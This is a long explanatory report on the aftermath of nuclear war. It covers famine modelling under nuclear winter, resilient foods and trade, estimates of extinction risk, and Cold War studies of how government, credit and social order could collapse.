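*Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) starts from the 150 Tg case and Xia's estimates of lost crops, grass and fish. Most of the team belonged to ALLFED, which also funded the work. Their model covers the ten years after the war month by month and finds the best use of the available food. It calculates the share of people who could have 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month if the rest had nothing.

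With no trade and no adaptation, that share is 15%. Rivers and colleagues put Xia's result at 19% under similar assumptions, so the two teams' starting estimates are close. The estimates diverge as Rivers and colleagues add adaptations.

| Adaptations, each added to those above | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Simple adaptations | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing, and people fed before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
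| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Each percentage point is about 77 million people. In the simple adaptations, countries stop turning food crops into biofuel after six months and stop feeding them to animals after a year, and people waste far less because food costs three times as much. Rationing saves grain and preserved meat for the coldest years. A further rule bans feeding edible crops to animals or turning them into fuel as long as anyone would go short of food.

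Without trade, that last rule alone raises the share from 37% to 51%, an increase of about 1.1 billion people. Five new food industries together add only slightly more, 17 points. The rule needs no technology, but Rivers and colleagues doubt that commercial incentives alone would make farmers cut feed fast enough, so governments might have to legislate for it before any disaster.

Resilient foods and trade also make each other more effective. Resilient foods add 17 points without trade but 40 points with it. Countries with long coastlines could soon grow more seaweed than their own people could eat, and sugar made from wood would come from countries with many paper mills. The surplus would have to be shipped to the countries that need it.

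The 109% shows what is physically possible, and is a poor forecast. "Trade" in the model means that the world pools its food as if it were one country, so hungry people get grain whether or not they can pay for it. This is closer to a vast aid programme than to today's grain market. The model also optimises food use across the whole decade at once, which no real ration office could do. Rivers and colleagues leave out war damage, riots, migration, hoarding and economic collapse, and accept that their percentages are upper limits on survival. Even so, the result undermines the idea that a severe nuclear winter must starve most of humanity because crops cannot grow. Jehn, who worked on the study, argues that the bottlenecks are distribution, trade and coordination, rather than physics or current technology. He adds that researchers have hardly begun to study how trade could continue after a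 nuclear war.

### Foods that could replace a lost harvest

García Martínez and colleagues call a food resilient if it could feed a large part of humanity, stay productive while resources are scarce, and reach full scale before food stocks run out.

The quickest way to get more food is for people to eat the crops that now go to animals and biofuels. Animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% goes to biofuels and other uses. A chicken needs about 8 calories of feed for each calorie of meat, and cattle need more than 30. García Martínez and colleagues report that the world would have about 70% more calories if people ate all of these crops themselves. At 150 Tg of soot, Argentina could not feed its own population if its meat and biofuel industries continued, but without them it could feed almost four times as many people. Brazil and Paraguay could also produce a large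 surplus by making this change. Australia, New Zealand and Uruguay might feed themselves even without it.

The new sources are less certain to succeed, and each has its own bottleneck. In Rivers's model, each raises the share of needs met by only 2 to 6 percentage points if there is no trade.

Farmers in the tropics could switch to crops that tolerate cold, such as potatoes, sugar beet, wheat and rapeseed. Rivers and colleagues assume that the switch would take ten months to affect yields and would raise the coldest year's harvest from 11% to 17% of normal. Farmers would need huge amounts of seed, quite possibly from abroad, for crops that many of them had never grown.

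Seaweed grows quickly in cold, dim water. Iodine and poor digestibility limit it to about 10% of the diet, and reaching even that level would require building 2,100 km² of farms every day. The farms would use about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times the 2016 production rate. People would also have to dry the seaweed in a cold, damp climate.

Simple plastic-sheet greenhouses keep crops warm, though they block some of the already scarce sunlight. Rivers and colleagues assume 190 million hectares of them, nearly the area of Mexico. Food grown in them would be fairly expensive, so poor countries might build few.

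Paper mills could turn wood fibre into sugar, and the model has two-thirds of the world's mills doing this. Sugar production could start quickly, but sugar provides only energy. Factories could also grow edible bacteria on natural gas to make a protein-rich powder. The technology already exists for animal feed, but the factories are expensive and take longer to build. Rivers and colleagues think that spending $30 million to $300 million on research and pilot projects before a disaster would make a successful expansion much more likely.

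An extreme case gives some idea of what industry could do by itself. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asked whether the United States could feed itself without trade if every crop on Earth died at once and could never grow again. Even in September, when American food stocks are lowest, they would last 21 to 22 months if people ate 2,100 kcal a day, wasted little and gave nothing edible to animals. In that time, the country could probably build enough factories that grow edible bacteria on natural gas to supply everyone's calories. The factories would cost about $530 billion and use about 16% of the country's natural gas output and 6% of its electricity. Richards warns that there would be little room for delay and that the bacteria would not be a complete diet. He chose the United States because few countries are better placed, so the result is weak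 evidence about countries such as Egypt. It also depends on an undamaged industrial economy, which the United States would not have after the 150 Tg war.

### What happens to farms without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) examines a worldwide loss of electricity in which industry stops but the climate stays normal. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere are one possible cause, because their electromagnetic pulse can wreck power grids. Farmers would lose powered irrigation at once. Fuel for tractors would last about a year. Fertiliser and pesticide would fall to about a tenth of normal in that year and then run out.

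The team fitted a statistical model to maps of actual yields, fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, and used it to predict yields without the industrial inputs.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The most productive farms lose the most yield. In Africa, where many farmers use few bought inputs, yields fall by about 26% in both periods, while in North America the loss grows from about 30% to almost 48%. Parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. These figures are probably too low, because the team had no usable data on seed supply or on how well farmers could return to older methods, and an earlier published estimate was a 60% loss. The method also has visible flaws, such as predicting that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides,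 which the team attributes partly to poor data.

A large nuclear war could cause both kinds of loss at once. Many of the ways to produce food under a dark sky would then be unavailable, because greenhouse sheeting, seaweed rope, wood sugar and gas-fed bacteria all come from factories. A country without electricity could still plant potatoes and slaughter its pigs, but it could not carry out most of the last step in Rivers's table.

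### How much food would still cross borders

Xia and colleagues assumed no trade, and the best result of Rivers and colleagues depends on full pooling of food. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what would happen between these extremes. They mapped trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans in 2022 and cut each country's exports in proportion to its loss of yield. For example, if a country's wheat yield fell by 30%, every country that imported its wheat received 30% less from it.

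In the model, 37 Tg of soot cut most countries' food imports by 50% to 100%. A loss of industry that reduced wheat yields by a similar amount cut most countries' imports by only 25% to 50%, because the damage was more evenly spread. Cold does most harm in the far north, where many of the big grain exporters are. Together, the two disasters cut many countries' imports by 70% to 100%. At 150 Tg, imports almost ceased for most countries, even without export bans.

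In the 37 Tg scenario, Australia was the only major wheat exporter left. India grew more wheat, but mostly for its own people. Rice trade held up better, with typical losses of 30% to 50%, because India is the leading exporter and stayed fairly warm. Removing the warring countries from the trade network made little further difference, since the cold had already ruined most of the important exports.

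Jehn and colleagues regard their results as a minimum, because frightened governments would probably ban exports. But their model is too rigid in that it doesn't let countries find new suppliers. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) criticises models that treat trade links as fixed. In the 2008 food crisis, a quarter of the 77 states in a UN survey acted to increase their food supply. One country's adaptation can hurt another, though, for instance if a rich importer outbids a poor one for the last shipload.

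### When rationing fails

Most of the steps between 15% and 109% depend on institutions. Rationing needs officials who keep honest lists and shops that accept ration cards. A ban on feeding wheat to pigs needs inspectors, and a grain shipment needs a seller who trusts that payment will arrive. In the Second World War, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands moved farmland from livestock and cash crops to staples, and price controls and rationing left the poorest Britons better fed than before the war. All three countries had suffered badly, but their governments, or the authorities that had replaced them, could still give orders that farmers followed.

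We can estimate the effect of losing such institutions from Rivers's table. When there is no trade, rationing and the ban on edible feed raise the share of food needs met from 29% to 51%. If the officials who ran these measures died or lost all authority, about 1.7 billion more people would go without food, even though the harvest would be no smaller. That is almost five times as many people as the explosions kill in Xia's estimate for the same war.

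Hunger would in turn damage the institutions that limit it. People who expect rationing to fail have good reason to hoard, and hoarding makes it fail sooner. Hungry officials leave their posts to look for food, and governments facing riots at home are less likely to honour export contracts. As more people starved, even governments that had survived the bombs could fall. Tarsia, the invented country that keeps its constitution through a famine, would have had to avoid this cycle through three consecutive bad harvests.

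The spiral might stop in the southern countries with food to spare. Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Uruguay could have working governments as well as surplus grain, and each would have to decide whether to sell it, give it away or store it against another bad year. According to Jehn and colleagues, the world's wheat trade would effectively end if Australia stopped exporting after a war that produced 37 Tg of soot. But these southern countries would still depend on imports. Jehn's review for the UN panel cites studies of island nations that farm with imported fuel, and of New Zealand's loss of medicines if trade collapsed. The southern exporters would therefore have a practical reason to keep feeding their suppliers, provided those suppliers could still produce fuel and medicines.

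## Could a nuclear war kill everyone, and how likely is that compared with a war humanity survives?

In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, explosions and hunger kill about 5.7 billion of 6.7 billion people. For humanity to go extinct, the remaining billion would have to die too, with no group anywhere large enough, well fed enough and healthy enough to keep having children through about a decade of cold.

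Few people have studied in detail whether a nuclear war could kill everyone, and most of them think it very unlikely with today's weapons. Forecasters think a war that kills hundreds of millions is between 14 and 53 times as likely as one that kills everyone. Both conclusions depend on judgement much more than on data.

### How few people are enough

Very small groups are at risk from inbreeding, which makes harmful recessive genes more likely to take effect. Geneticists measure the risk with the effective population size, Nₑ. This is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and similar family sizes, that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. Inbreeding rises by about 1/(2Nₑ) in each generation, which is 1% if Nₑ is 50 and 5% if it is 10.

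In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed an effective population size (Nₑ) of 50 to avoid serious harm in the short term and 500 to keep the ability to adapt in the long term. Richard Frankham and colleagues argued in 2014 that both numbers should be at least doubled. The actual population has to be larger than Nₑ, often several times larger, because some people have no children and others have many.

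Luisa Rodriguez (2020) uses a minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* The number of people needed may be several times higher. But even 5,000 people would be fewer than one in a million of those alive today, and a group below the minimum is not certain to die out. Rodriguez cites genetic research finding that the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew quickly.

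### Three catastrophes, from half dead to nearly all dead

Rodriguez asks whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She starts from a world population of 8 billion and assumes that governments and industrial food, water and power systems have all failed worldwide at the same time, for more than six months.

| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Her guess at who lives through the aftermath | Extinction |
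|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None (a pandemic, say) | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

(One sentence in her discussion of the last case calls extinction "fairly likely", but this seems to be a slip, since her summary and her closing judgement both say the opposite.)

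In the first case, she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, the food and other goods left in shops and warehouses would last billions of people only several months to a year. She expects armed groups to fight over them until few enough people were left for the remaining supplies to last longer, perhaps a decade. Survivors would use this "grace period" to learn to live without industry. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she thinks more than 50 million of them would still have the skills and supplies to feed themselves. She cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers, or up to 3 billion people with advanced traditional farming and a mostly vegetarian diet.

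Survivors of a nuclear war might starve because they don't know how to find or prepare the food around them, as well-equipped European explorers did in places where local people lived comfortably. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved the explorers and found almost all of it. This is mildly reassuring, though survivors who had the handbook would still have to learn from it while hungry.

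The second case is closest to a large nuclear war. Rodriguez expects cooling of 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so people could still farm in Australia and New Zealand and possibly in parts of South America and central Africa. Elsewhere they would have to live on stored food, fish and whatever they could grow in the cold. She interviewed several experts, including David Denkenberger, the director of ALLFED. They did not expect even a fairly extreme loss of sunlight to push humanity below the minimum viable population.

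Radiation would add to the deaths but probably not reach everyone. A 1983 study found that a war with 10,000 megatons of explosive yield would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Rodriguez puts the American and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons and scales the area down in proportion, to 7.5%. That area could still contain billions of people, because 95% of humanity lives on 10% of the land. Some of the world's 440 or so civilian reactors might also melt down if left untended. But Australia has only one reactor, and the Chernobyl accident contaminated an area equal to about 2% of the country, most of it not lethally.

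A nuclear war alone would probably not produce the third case. Another 999 of every 1,000 survivors in Xia's worst result would have to die, so Rodriguez adds biological weapons to the scenario. With 800,000 people left, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, so spoilage would matter more than quantity. The new danger is that survivors might be scattered in groups too small to sustain themselves. If they lived in groups of ten, spread evenly over the Earth's land, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez thinks at least some groups would meet within a generation, since people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and petrol would stay usable for about five years.

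Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors.

### Shared dangers

Much of Rodriguez's confidence comes from the number of separate groups that would all have to fail. If there are n groups, and each has the same chance p of dying out independently of the rest, the chance that all of them die out is pⁿ. This shrinks very quickly as n grows. But some dangers would threaten every group at once. If c is the chance of a shared disaster that kills everybody, then

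P(extinction) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The table applies this to her 800,000 survivors. The third column follows her calculations, and the last column adds an illustrative 1% chance of a shared disaster.

| Groups | Chance that each dies out | Extinction if groups are independent | With a 1% shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 people | 99% | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 80 of 10,000 people | 90% | 0.02% | 1.02% |
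| 80 of 10,000 people | 99% | 45% | 45% |
| 8 of 100,000 people | 80% | 17% | 18% |

In the first two rows, nearly all the risk comes from the shared disaster, and having more groups doesn't reduce it. Rodriguez accepts that her calculations underestimate the risk if the groups' fates are linked, and she names cold and social distrust as possible links. She still considers independence a fairly robust assumption when the survivors are few and scattered. Independence is plausible for floods and local epidemics but much less so for a decade of failed harvests.

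Conflict could be another link. She expects fighting to die down once there is enough food for those who remain, because by then fighting would be more dangerous than sharing. But people might not recognise that moment, and they could do lasting damage before it. A commenter on her essay points out that starving people might hunt and gather edible species to extinction, leaving the land able to support fewer hunter-gatherers than in prehistory. The commenter adds that if a population far too large for the land to feed shared its food equally, everyone would starve.

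Rodriguez doubts that survivors who could barely feed themselves would be able to launch a nuclear attack with the remaining weapons, or that one could reach small groups spread over continents. The first point is weaker than the second. The National Academies committee expects states to hold back about half their stockpiles, so a government or submarine crew that outlived the first war could still have working missiles. Rodriguez does acknowledge that if the cold drove all survivors into one region, such as part of Australia, a single strike, drought or epidemic might kill them all.

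Arsenals may also change. They were several times larger in the 1980s and could be again. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a 2020 essay by Jeffrey Ladish, argues that direct extinction is improbable. In reply to a comment, Ladish limited this claim to present risks and agreed that the risk could become much worse if states built more or different warheads and combined them with other weapons of mass destruction.

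### Islands that could feed themselves

In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2023), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries to find places where a whole society might survive. They first assessed whether each country could feed its own people in a severe nuclear winter, and then how resilient it was in other ways, such as its energy supply and manufacturing. The Jerusalem Post lists Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most promising.

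Even Vanuatu, with over 300,000 inhabitants, has far more people than any estimate of the minimum viable population. Extinction would require the populations of all five countries to die out, along with every pocket of survivors on the continents. Four of the five are in or beside the South Pacific, but Iceland is near the Arctic Circle, so a regional disaster could not reach them all. Australia, however, is an American ally and might be a target. Boyd and Wilson also hope that such islands could help restart complex technological society elsewhere, which is much harder than keeping a few thousand people alive.

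*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Turchin and Green, 2018) reports the view of Karim Jebari and Nick Beckstead that most disasters are either too small or too large for a refuge to matter. Plenty of people survive a small disaster without a refuge, and a large one kills the people inside the refuge too. A nuclear winter is one of the more likely disasters to fall in between, because it would be long and severe but uneven and temporary.

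### The case for fearing extinction

Brian Toon, who has studied nuclear winter since 1983, thinks the death toll could come close to the whole population. According to CISAC's notice for his October 2026 lecture, explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, ten times as many as fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could together destroy world agriculture and kill ten times as many people as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet".

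The second factor of ten matters most, and it is a round number. Applying it to Xia's 360 million direct deaths gives 3.6 billion, less than half of today's population. Toon says deaths from environmental change are difficult to predict, unlike those from blast and burns. Social breakdown is the strongest part of the argument because famine models that give each survivor a full ration leave it out.

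Toon also compares nuclear war with the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brian Toon on nuclear winter, asteroids, volcanos and the future of humanity*, he says that after the impact smoke blocked the sunlight, plankton stopped growing and the fish that depended on it starved, and he calls this "a very definite parallel". About 75% of known species died out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter why study it now* (2026) reports that Toon and Alan Robock develop the comparison in their book *Earth in Flames* (2025), but emphasise that humans, unlike dinosaurs, can prevent their own extinction.

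The impact shows that a dark sky can cause mass extinction, but it was a far larger event. Charles Bardeen, Toon and colleagues modelled it in 2017 with 15,000 Tg of soot, a hundred times as much as in the 150 Tg war. A quarter of known species survived the impact without the granaries, greenhouses and fishing boats that humans have.

Toon's conclusion is compatible with Rodriguez's. If a war killed 99% of humanity, the deaths would approach the population of the planet, but about 80 million people would still be alive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* comes closer to disagreeing with Rodriguez. It argues that a decade of ice-age temperatures would starve most people, and raises the question of whether the rest could live among the chemical and radioactive poisons released from destroyed cities. Rodriguez considers the radiation but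 not the chemicals. The article leaves the question open, stating that there is essentially no way to answer it without fighting the war.

### What the probability estimates measure

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war within the next hundred years at about one in a thousand. That figure includes a permanent collapse that leaves people alive, so his figure for extinction alone must be lower. He says such numbers are rough judgements that could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way.

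In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, forecast the risks of catastrophe and extinction separately. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

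In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the same institute used a lower threshold and an earlier date, asking 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045.

| Source | Event | Period | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 100 years from 2020 | 0.1% (Ord alone) | – |
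| 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | To 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons reduce humanity below 5,000 | To 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| 2024 study | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | To 2045 | 5% | 1% |

All the group figures are medians.

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* judged that nuclear conflict with famine had an "extinction potential" before 2100, despite its low probability (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). This assessment adds little independent evidence because the commission relied on the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, according to Anderson (2026) in *Is The World Ending?*. The commission's co-chair described the risk only as "non-zero".

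The commission also estimated that nuclear conflict would cause about 133 million deaths, according to 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026). That would be surprisingly low for a war that caused famine, since hunger alone kills 255 million people in Xia's mildest case. If the figure is instead an average over futures with and without a war, a 4% chance of war would imply about 3.3 billion deaths if one happened.

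### The ratio and its foundations

The tournament's figures can be used to compare the chances of the two kinds of war. Let C be the chance of a nuclear catastrophe and X the chance of nuclear extinction. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe includes extinction, so the chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives is C − X. The ratio of that chance to the chance of extinction is (C − X)/X.

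This ratio is (4 − 0.074)/0.074, or about 53, for the superforecasters and (8 − 0.55)/0.55, or about 14, for the experts. The medians imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction for the superforecasters, and about 7% for the experts. On Rodriguez's reasoning, even 2% looks high for a war fought with present arsenals, because most wars that kill a tenth of humanity would leave billions alive. But forecasts to 2100 also have to allow for larger arsenals and new weapons, and the tournament counts humanity as extinct if only 4,000 people remain, even though such a population might recover.

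The exact ratio deserves little trust. The ratio of two group medians may differ from the ratio a typical member of the group believes, and only about a dozen of the tournament's 80 experts specialised in nuclear risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. No one can check a forecast for 2100 that soon, and no one would survive to check a correct forecast of extinction.

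The forecasts also fit together poorly. If the superforecasters' 1% risk of a war that kills 10 million people by 2045 continued at the same yearly rate, it would reach about 3.7% by 2100. That is slightly below the 4% forecast in the 2022 tournament for a war that kills about 800 million. Different people answered the two questions two years apart, but the deadlier war should still be clearly less likely.

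History only loosely limits estimates of the chance of nuclear war. Even if the chance of a nuclear attack had been 3.6% a year since 1945, there would have been a 5% chance of going 81 years without one, as the world has. The same record also fits a yearly chance close to zero. No large nuclear war has ever happened, so estimates of the share that would kill everyone rest on arguments like Rodriguez's. She spent two or three hours on radiation and about an hour on natural disasters, and calls her essay a first step.

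The evidence suggests that a nuclear war humanity survives is more likely than one that kills everyone, but the evidence for how much more likely is much weaker. A war can kill hundreds of millions in many ways, whereas extinction also requires every island, food store and fishing village to fail to keep people alive. But if the superforecasters' figure for extinction were ten times too low, the ratio of the two probabilities would fall from 53 to about 4, and if it were ten times too high, the ratio would rise to about 540.

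## How could government, trade and social order break down?

Survivors of a nuclear war would need someone to share out the remaining fuel, pay the people who repair power lines and decide who owns the houses still standing. In most countries, the state does these jobs, or banks and companies that rely on the state do them. Some of these arrangements would fail within minutes of the first explosions, and others only after governments, banks and companies had failed to keep their promises for months.

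No modern state has lost its leaders, power grid, fuel supply and banks in the same week, so accounts of what would follow rely on reasoning, rough models and evidence from much smaller disasters. These accounts are fairly consistent about how one failure would lead to another, but they differ on how far the damage would spread. A heavily attacked country could lose its national institutions even if many of its factories survived, while one that lost only its foreign trade would probably keep its government, at least at first.

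### How one failure leads to the next

A strike on the capital can kill a country's leaders at once. Most public services can run for a while without them, since a police sergeant in a provincial town doesn't need orders from the cabinet to go on patrol. But nobody has clear authority to make unusual decisions, such as seizing diesel from a private depot or closing the banks for a week.

After a nuclear war, nobody would know how much diesel was left. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, expects most of the bodies that would count the damage to be out of action. A weakened government would still struggle to take stock later, because people would be reluctant to admit to having anything useful for fear that officials might confiscate it.

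Power and communications could fail even if every minister survived. Explosions would break lines and substations near their targets, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude burst could reach much further. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) lists possible effects ranging from minor electrical disturbances to the complete collapse of the grid. Without electricity, water pumps stop, phone masts shut down when their batteries run out, and petrol stations cannot pump fuel from their tanks. Engineers need telephones, which also depend on power, to coordinate the restart of a dead grid. Some engineers would also stay at home with their families or refuse to enter areas with fallout.

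Fuel could run short because a few large plants refine most of it. The Office of Technology Assessment examined a hypothetical Soviet attack on American oil refineries with ten missiles carrying 100 warheads. The attack would kill about 5 million people, roughly one in 45, but destroy 64% of the country's refining capacity. The agency thought the government might have to ban commuting by car, which would force people in the suburbs to move house or walk a long way to a bus stop.

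Payments depend on both power and communications. A US commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks concluded in 2008 that people would have to use cash once cards and cash machines stopped working, and might end up bartering if repairs were slow. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) cite this finding in their review of the economic research in *Global Nuclear Effects*. They note that banks are less likely to lose all their records than they were in the 1980s because they now keep backups in several places, but nobody can read the backups without electricity.

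Credit could collapse even if banks' computer records survived. Many borrowers would be dead, and many of the houses and factories that secured their loans would be rubble. Standard insurance policies exclude nuclear war, so the losses would fall on owners and lenders. A bank with losses on that scale would be insolvent and could not lend a haulage firm the money for next month's fuel and wages.

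Without recorded wages and sales, a government has little to tax. It can print money to pay its police, but the money is useful only if shops have something to sell. Unpaid officers go home to look after their own families. Courts that have lost the property registers cannot establish who owns a warehouse, and the Office of Technology Assessment points out that people will not invest in, or even repair, a building that somebody else may claim.

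These failures also make each other worse. The agency notes that people are reluctant to go to work if looters might empty their homes while they are out. Poor policing therefore leaves the power station with fewer workers, which prolongs blackouts and leaves even less to pay the police with.

Public belief in the state is usually the last thing to collapse. People put up with blackouts and queues for a long time if they expect normal service to return, but they stop obeying when enough of their neighbours have found the ration shop empty. After that, people might not queue for food even if the government had some to distribute.

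| Failure | What it causes | What could stop it spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and records | Nobody has clear authority over scarce supplies | Known successors outside the capital; copies of registers elsewhere |
| Power and communications | Loss of water, fuel pumps and card payments | Small grids that can run alone; spare transformers; radio |
| Fuel and transport | Missed food deliveries; stranded repair crews | Fuel kept for farms, food lorries and repairs |
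| Payments and credit | Unpaid wages; no trade with strangers | Ration cards; emergency cash; a freeze on debts |
| Tax, police and courts | Unsafe roads; disputed property | Wages in food; local courts with simple rules |
| Belief in the state | Disobedience, even where supplies exist | Small promises that officials can keep |

A government could probably stop the breakdown from spreading most easily by securing fuel and wages. If it controls even a modest stock of diesel and grain, it can feed its police and electricians, who can protect and repair most other systems. Replacing leaders helps less if the new ones have no supplies to distribute.

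### The race against empty warehouses

The Office of Technology Assessment describes the first years after a large attack as a race to restore production before survivors use up existing stocks. They reach what the agency calls viability when production matches what they consume and wear out. If the stocks run out first, consumption has to fall to the level of production. Hungrier and worse-equipped workers then produce less, so both keep falling. The agency warned that the United States might have the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages by the time the decline stopped.

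A simple calculation shows how much depends on organisation. Let D be the initial gap between production and needs, as a share of normal monthly needs, and let g be the amount by which production rises each month, on the same scale. If production rises steadily, the gap closes after D/g months. Until then, survivors have to draw on stocks, and the total they use, measured in months of normal needs, is

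stock used = D² / 2g

Suppose, using invented numbers, that production covers 40% of needs after the war, so the gap D is 0.6, and that the country has enough stocks to meet six months of full needs. If production rises by 3 percentage points a month, survivors use all six months' worth and just reach viability. If unsafe roads and unpaid wages slow the rise to 2 points a month, they need nine months' worth and run out. But if rationing also cuts needs by a fifth, the gap falls to 0.4 and they need only four months' worth, even at the slower pace. The bombs destroy the same factories in all three cases, so the outcomes differ only because of road safety, wages and rationing.

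Production would depend on workers having a reason to turn up, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered three ways of paying them. Barter is clumsy, and ration cards for those who work would require a stronger government than the United States would probably have left. A working currency would be best but hard to establish. The agency thought that regions might issue their own money and treat trade with each other as foreign trade, which would get people back to work but would also be a step towards the country's break-up.

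### What the Cold War studies concluded

The US government had paid for research on these questions well before 1979. In *Vulnerabilities of Social Structure*, Vestermark, Heer and colleagues (1966) examined the social effects of a nuclear attack for the Office of Civil Defense. But much of the early work counted factories, and its results were often optimistic. In 1973 the economists Francis Dresch and Sanford Baum estimated that US output could return to 80% of its pre-war level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack. A 1987 review at Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that the economy could recover from even large exchanges within a few years. As Stoutland and colleagues observe, most of these studies assumed that property rights, law enforcement and the profit motive would still work after the war, which is uncertain.

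The Office of Technology Assessment did not make that assumption, and it looked at attacks of very different sizes.

| Attack | Deaths | What the agency expected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One city, Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million | Overwhelmed hospitals, with help from the rest of the country |
| Ten missiles on US oil refineries | About 5 million | Strict fuel allocation; recovery possible |
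| US military targets | Up to 20 million | A viable economy, but great disorganisation |
| Thousands of warheads on US forces, industry and cities | Perhaps 100 million | Possible regional break-up and a much poorer economy |

The military attack in the third row could kill four times as many people as the attack on refineries, but it would leave the economy fundamentally sound. Office of Technology Assessment analysts wrote that the main task would be ending disruption and disorganisation rather than rebuilding. Only the largest attack led them to doubt whether the United States would ever again be an organised, industrial and powerful country.

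The agency expected that attack to change politics. Relief programmes would disappoint people and weaken their confidence in the federal government, and power might shift to local authorities. Martial law was also possible, though the agency thought that local commanders might do much as they liked, even if control was central in theory. A government might force people with intact houses to take in families without one, which would call the right to private property into question. Survivors might also decide not to rebuild large cities, since these would be obvious targets in the next war. The agency doubted that most Americans would support a dictatorship, but gave no evidence for this.

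An American attack on the Soviet Union would have killed a disproportionate number of ethnic Russians, because most of them lived in cities. They made up about 48.5% of the population and dominated Soviet politics, so these losses would have loosened their control over the other nationalities. The Communist Party would probably have lost a smaller share of its members than the country as a whole, because it had members everywhere and its own blast shelters. The same kind of attack could therefore break up one state along ethnic lines and another along regional ones, depending on who lived near the targets.

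The agency also commissioned a short story from a young journalist. Randall's *Charlottesville* (1979) imagines a small Virginia city after an all-out war. According to a summary in Physics Today that year, no bomb hits the city, but its economy and social life collapse anyway. The story became a key source for *The Day After*, a television film that shaped how Americans pictured the aftermath of a nuclear war more than any official table did. The story plausibly illustrates how a chain of failures might reach a place with no physical damage, but its value as evidence is about the same as that of Tarsia and Merrow.

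*Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, a December 1979 study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), noted that four official bodies had independently returned to the subject that year after several quiet years. One was Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production, for which Arthur Katz wrote *Economic and social consequences of nuclear attacks on the United States* (1979). His book *Life After Nuclear War* (1982) covered the survivors' social, economic and political condition as well as the physical damage.

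In the same year, Katz and Sima Osdoby wrote a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that compared an attack on military targets with one on urban areas. They argued that planners had greatly understated the damage to society, and asked whether deterrence therefore needed far fewer weapons than either side had. According to Stoutland and colleagues, the paper predicted that mass defaults, unpaid wages and lost financial records would bring down lenders and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It estimated that recovery, if it happened at all, might take 40 or 50 years.

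*Islands of Survival*, Reason's review of Katz's book, objected that some of the book's conclusions rested on theory rather than fact, and that many of its projections assumed little or no preparation. The second objection is partly right, because a government can copy its records and store grain in advance, and both would slow the chain of failures. However, it can do much less to prepare for the deaths of millions of borrowers.

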